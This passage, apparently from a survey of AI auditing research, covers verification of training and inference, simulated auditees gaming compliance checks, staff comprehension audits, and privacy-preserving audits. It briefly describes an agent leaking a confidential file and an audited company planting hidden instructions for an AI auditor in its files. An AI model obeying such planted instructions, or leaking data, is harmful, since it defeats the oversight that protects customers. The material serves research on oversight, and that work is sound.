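| Corrupts 10% of the training examples | 20% at random | 36% |
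| Corrupts 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 98% |
| Alters 20% of the model's parameters | 30% at random | 51% |

Skipping steps affects many blocks, so a small sample is enough to detect it. Altering the parameters in a single step affects very few, so a small sample could miss it. Corrupted examples also affect few blocks, but they have to enter through the blocks that take in data, so a customer who suspects this attack can check only those.

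Saving and hashing the numbers added 18 to 36 per cent to training time for this model and used 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage. Checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds. Training time increased by a smaller percentage for larger models, but Jin and colleagues tested none with more than 14 billion parameters, so the overhead for the most advanced systems is uncertain.

The method assumes that nobody can break into the enclave and that the provider cannot predict which blocks the customer will choose. It must also tolerate small rounding differences between machines. When a model runs in a common low-precision number format, these differences are large enough to hide deliberate tampering. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking answers.

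*IMMACULATE* (2026) randomly checks a provider's answers. It assumes that a rational provider gains only by cheating on many requests, which is reasonable for a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. The assumption fails if a single request is valuable enough, such as one that lets an attacker copy a customer's files. *DiFR* (2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy and can detect a heavily compressed version within 300 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

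None of these checks shows whether the model behaved acceptably. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, the computation may still match, because the company ran the right model on the right input. Behavioural tests can reveal a harmful answer, but Jin and colleagues point out that they cannot establish whether the provider trained the model as agreed or is serving the expected version.

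In a two-layer audit, spot checks might be most useful when applied to the monitor. An auditor who has measured the miss rate of one version of the monitor could use them to confirm that the company still runs that version and hasn't replaced it with a cheaper one.

### Companies that adapt to the audit

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports one figure, such as the share of its decisions that meet a standard, to an auditor in each of 12 rounds. In some rounds, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap between the two is too large for chance to explain. The auditor tolerates a larger gap when the report is based on fewer cases.

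Three of the simulated companies cheat as follows:

- One always overstates its figure by five percentage points.
- One overstates by the same amount but bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000.
- One learns which rounds the auditor has chosen, reports honestly in those and overstates in the others.

The table shows how many rounds passed, on average, before each audit policy caught them.

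| Audit policy | Always overstates | Uses fewer cases | Knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in the sixth round | 5.0 | never | never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | never | never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | never | never |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | 2.0 | 2.0 | never |
| Two fixed rounds, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | never | never |

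Random audits caught steady overstatement soonest, partly because the periodic auditor didn't start until the third round. A periodic auditor who started in the first round would have caught this company immediately. The escalating policy was slower to catch it but left only four rounds unaudited, compared with eight under the periodic and random policies, because it audited every remaining round once it found a gap.

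The auditor caught the company that used fewer cases only when it required a minimum sample size. With 1,000 cases, the auditor allows a gap of about three points, but with 100 cases it allows almost ten, so an overstatement of five points passes. The escalating auditor became suspicious of this company and audited it more often, but applied the same allowance every time. However, a minimum sample size also penalises an honest company that has few cases to report.

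No audit policy caught the company that knew the schedule. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random audit rounds secret, the company had to either overstate without knowing when it would be audited or guess which rounds to report honestly. Audits caught the company under both strategies in all 30 simulations, after an average of 1.3 and 2.1 rounds respectively. A company that reports honestly in four of the 12 rounds escapes only if those are the four audited rounds, a chance of 1 in 495.

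The simulation is much simpler than a real audit. The companies follow fixed strategies instead of weighing gains against penalties, as companies in an inspection game would. The auditor always learns the true figure. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the overstatement partly because it would go undetected with 100 cases but not with 1,000. The results therefore show weaknesses in particular policies, but not how often real companies exploit them.

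The auditor's rule flags an honest company in about 5 per cent of audited rounds, so an honest company audited four times has nearly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter rule lowers that chance to about 6 per cent but takes longer to catch some cheats. Under the stricter rule, periodic audits took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that reports the best of five estimates.

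An AI company could use the same trick by leaving difficult customers out of its monthly report on violations. To prevent this, an auditor could require the report to cover a minimum share of sessions.

### Testing whether staff understand AI's research

A company's staff cannot supervise AI agents properly if they no longer understand the work the agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test this understanding with something like an oral examination. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, study it, and then spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. The staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

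The team passes if each important aspect of the work has at least one member who can explain it. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. The company gets only short notice so that staff have little time to cram. It proposes who will attend, but the auditors check the names against the project's history and can call in others. The auditors must hold every audit the random draw selects, even if the project looks harmless.

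Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many random audits it would take to find at least one failure. The last row uses the same formula with a lower failure rate.

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits are enough to detect research that nobody properly understands only if it makes up at least a quarter of the company's research. Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect this kind of systematic loss of understanding. For rarer failures, they recommend choosing which projects to audit by risk.

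The figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors always recognise them. If auditors recognised only 80 per cent of failures, they would need 21 audits instead of 17.

Nobody has piloted the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months. It would need around 1,000 hours of their time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours from the company's staff. At that pace, 459 audits would take more than four years and about 21,000 auditor hours.

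Bodkin and colleagues also found signs that people are examining code less closely. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line on AI-assisted changes in open-source AI projects had fallen to 36 per cent of the early 2024 average for all changes. Comments per line on changes with no detected AI use had fallen to 46 per cent of that average. Fewer comments do not prove that reviewers understand less, and open-source projects may differ from AI companies.

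### What outsiders need to see, and what it costs

Agents' sessions can contain medical records, legal advice and trade secrets. An auditor who reads 3,000 sessions may see private information about as many customers, none of whom agreed to it. How much the auditor needs to see depends on the rule being checked. Checking whether somebody approved an email requires only the recipient, a hash of the attachment and the record of approval, but a person or program has to read the email to check whether it revealed confidential information.

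Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim. *Mandato* (2026) proposes replacing sensitive values in the log with hashes, so that the company can disclose a particular value later without keeping personal data in bulk. Karamuk and colleagues' protocol also hides the contents of every session outside the sample, but repeated audits expose more. If an auditor drew a new 10 per cent sample of the same deployments every year, it would have seen about 65 per cent of them after ten years.

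Sessions that the company deletes at a customer's request are harder to handle, because Karamuk and colleagues' rules count a selected session as a failure if the company cannot produce it. A scheme that permits these deletions would need to list the deleted sessions separately and state on the certificate what share of the work the auditor could not examine.

An AI auditor could also read private sessions on the human auditor's behalf. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), Rowstron places one inside a secure enclave. Someone outside asks it questions, and it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". About 40 questions can therefore reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to copy a database. Rowstron tried the method on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code implemented the system the paper described.

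Eighty bits can still be too many for a customer, because one true-or-false answer could reveal whether a named person has a disease. The scheme would therefore have to restrict the content of the questions as well as their number. The audited company could also hide instructions to the AI auditor in its files. The system would keep evidence of this but could not prevent it. The prototype can use a powerful outside model for difficult judgements, but the model's provider then sees some of the private data.

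*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a service that uses encrypted data to score the risk of an agent's next action. Only the user can decrypt the score and decide whether the agent may proceed. This suits a user who wants advice without revealing the task. An external auditor would need a different arrangement, because if only the company could read the scores, it could withhold the bad ones.

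Companies also resist audits to protect their models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to a model's internal workings. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in detecting a developer who passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. A company could therefore offer more queries in place of internal access for some audits but not for others. Both tests used small, purpose-built models, so this trade-off may differ for commercial systems.

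So far, companies have mostly set the terms of outside audits. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Better sampling software would not have changed those conditions.
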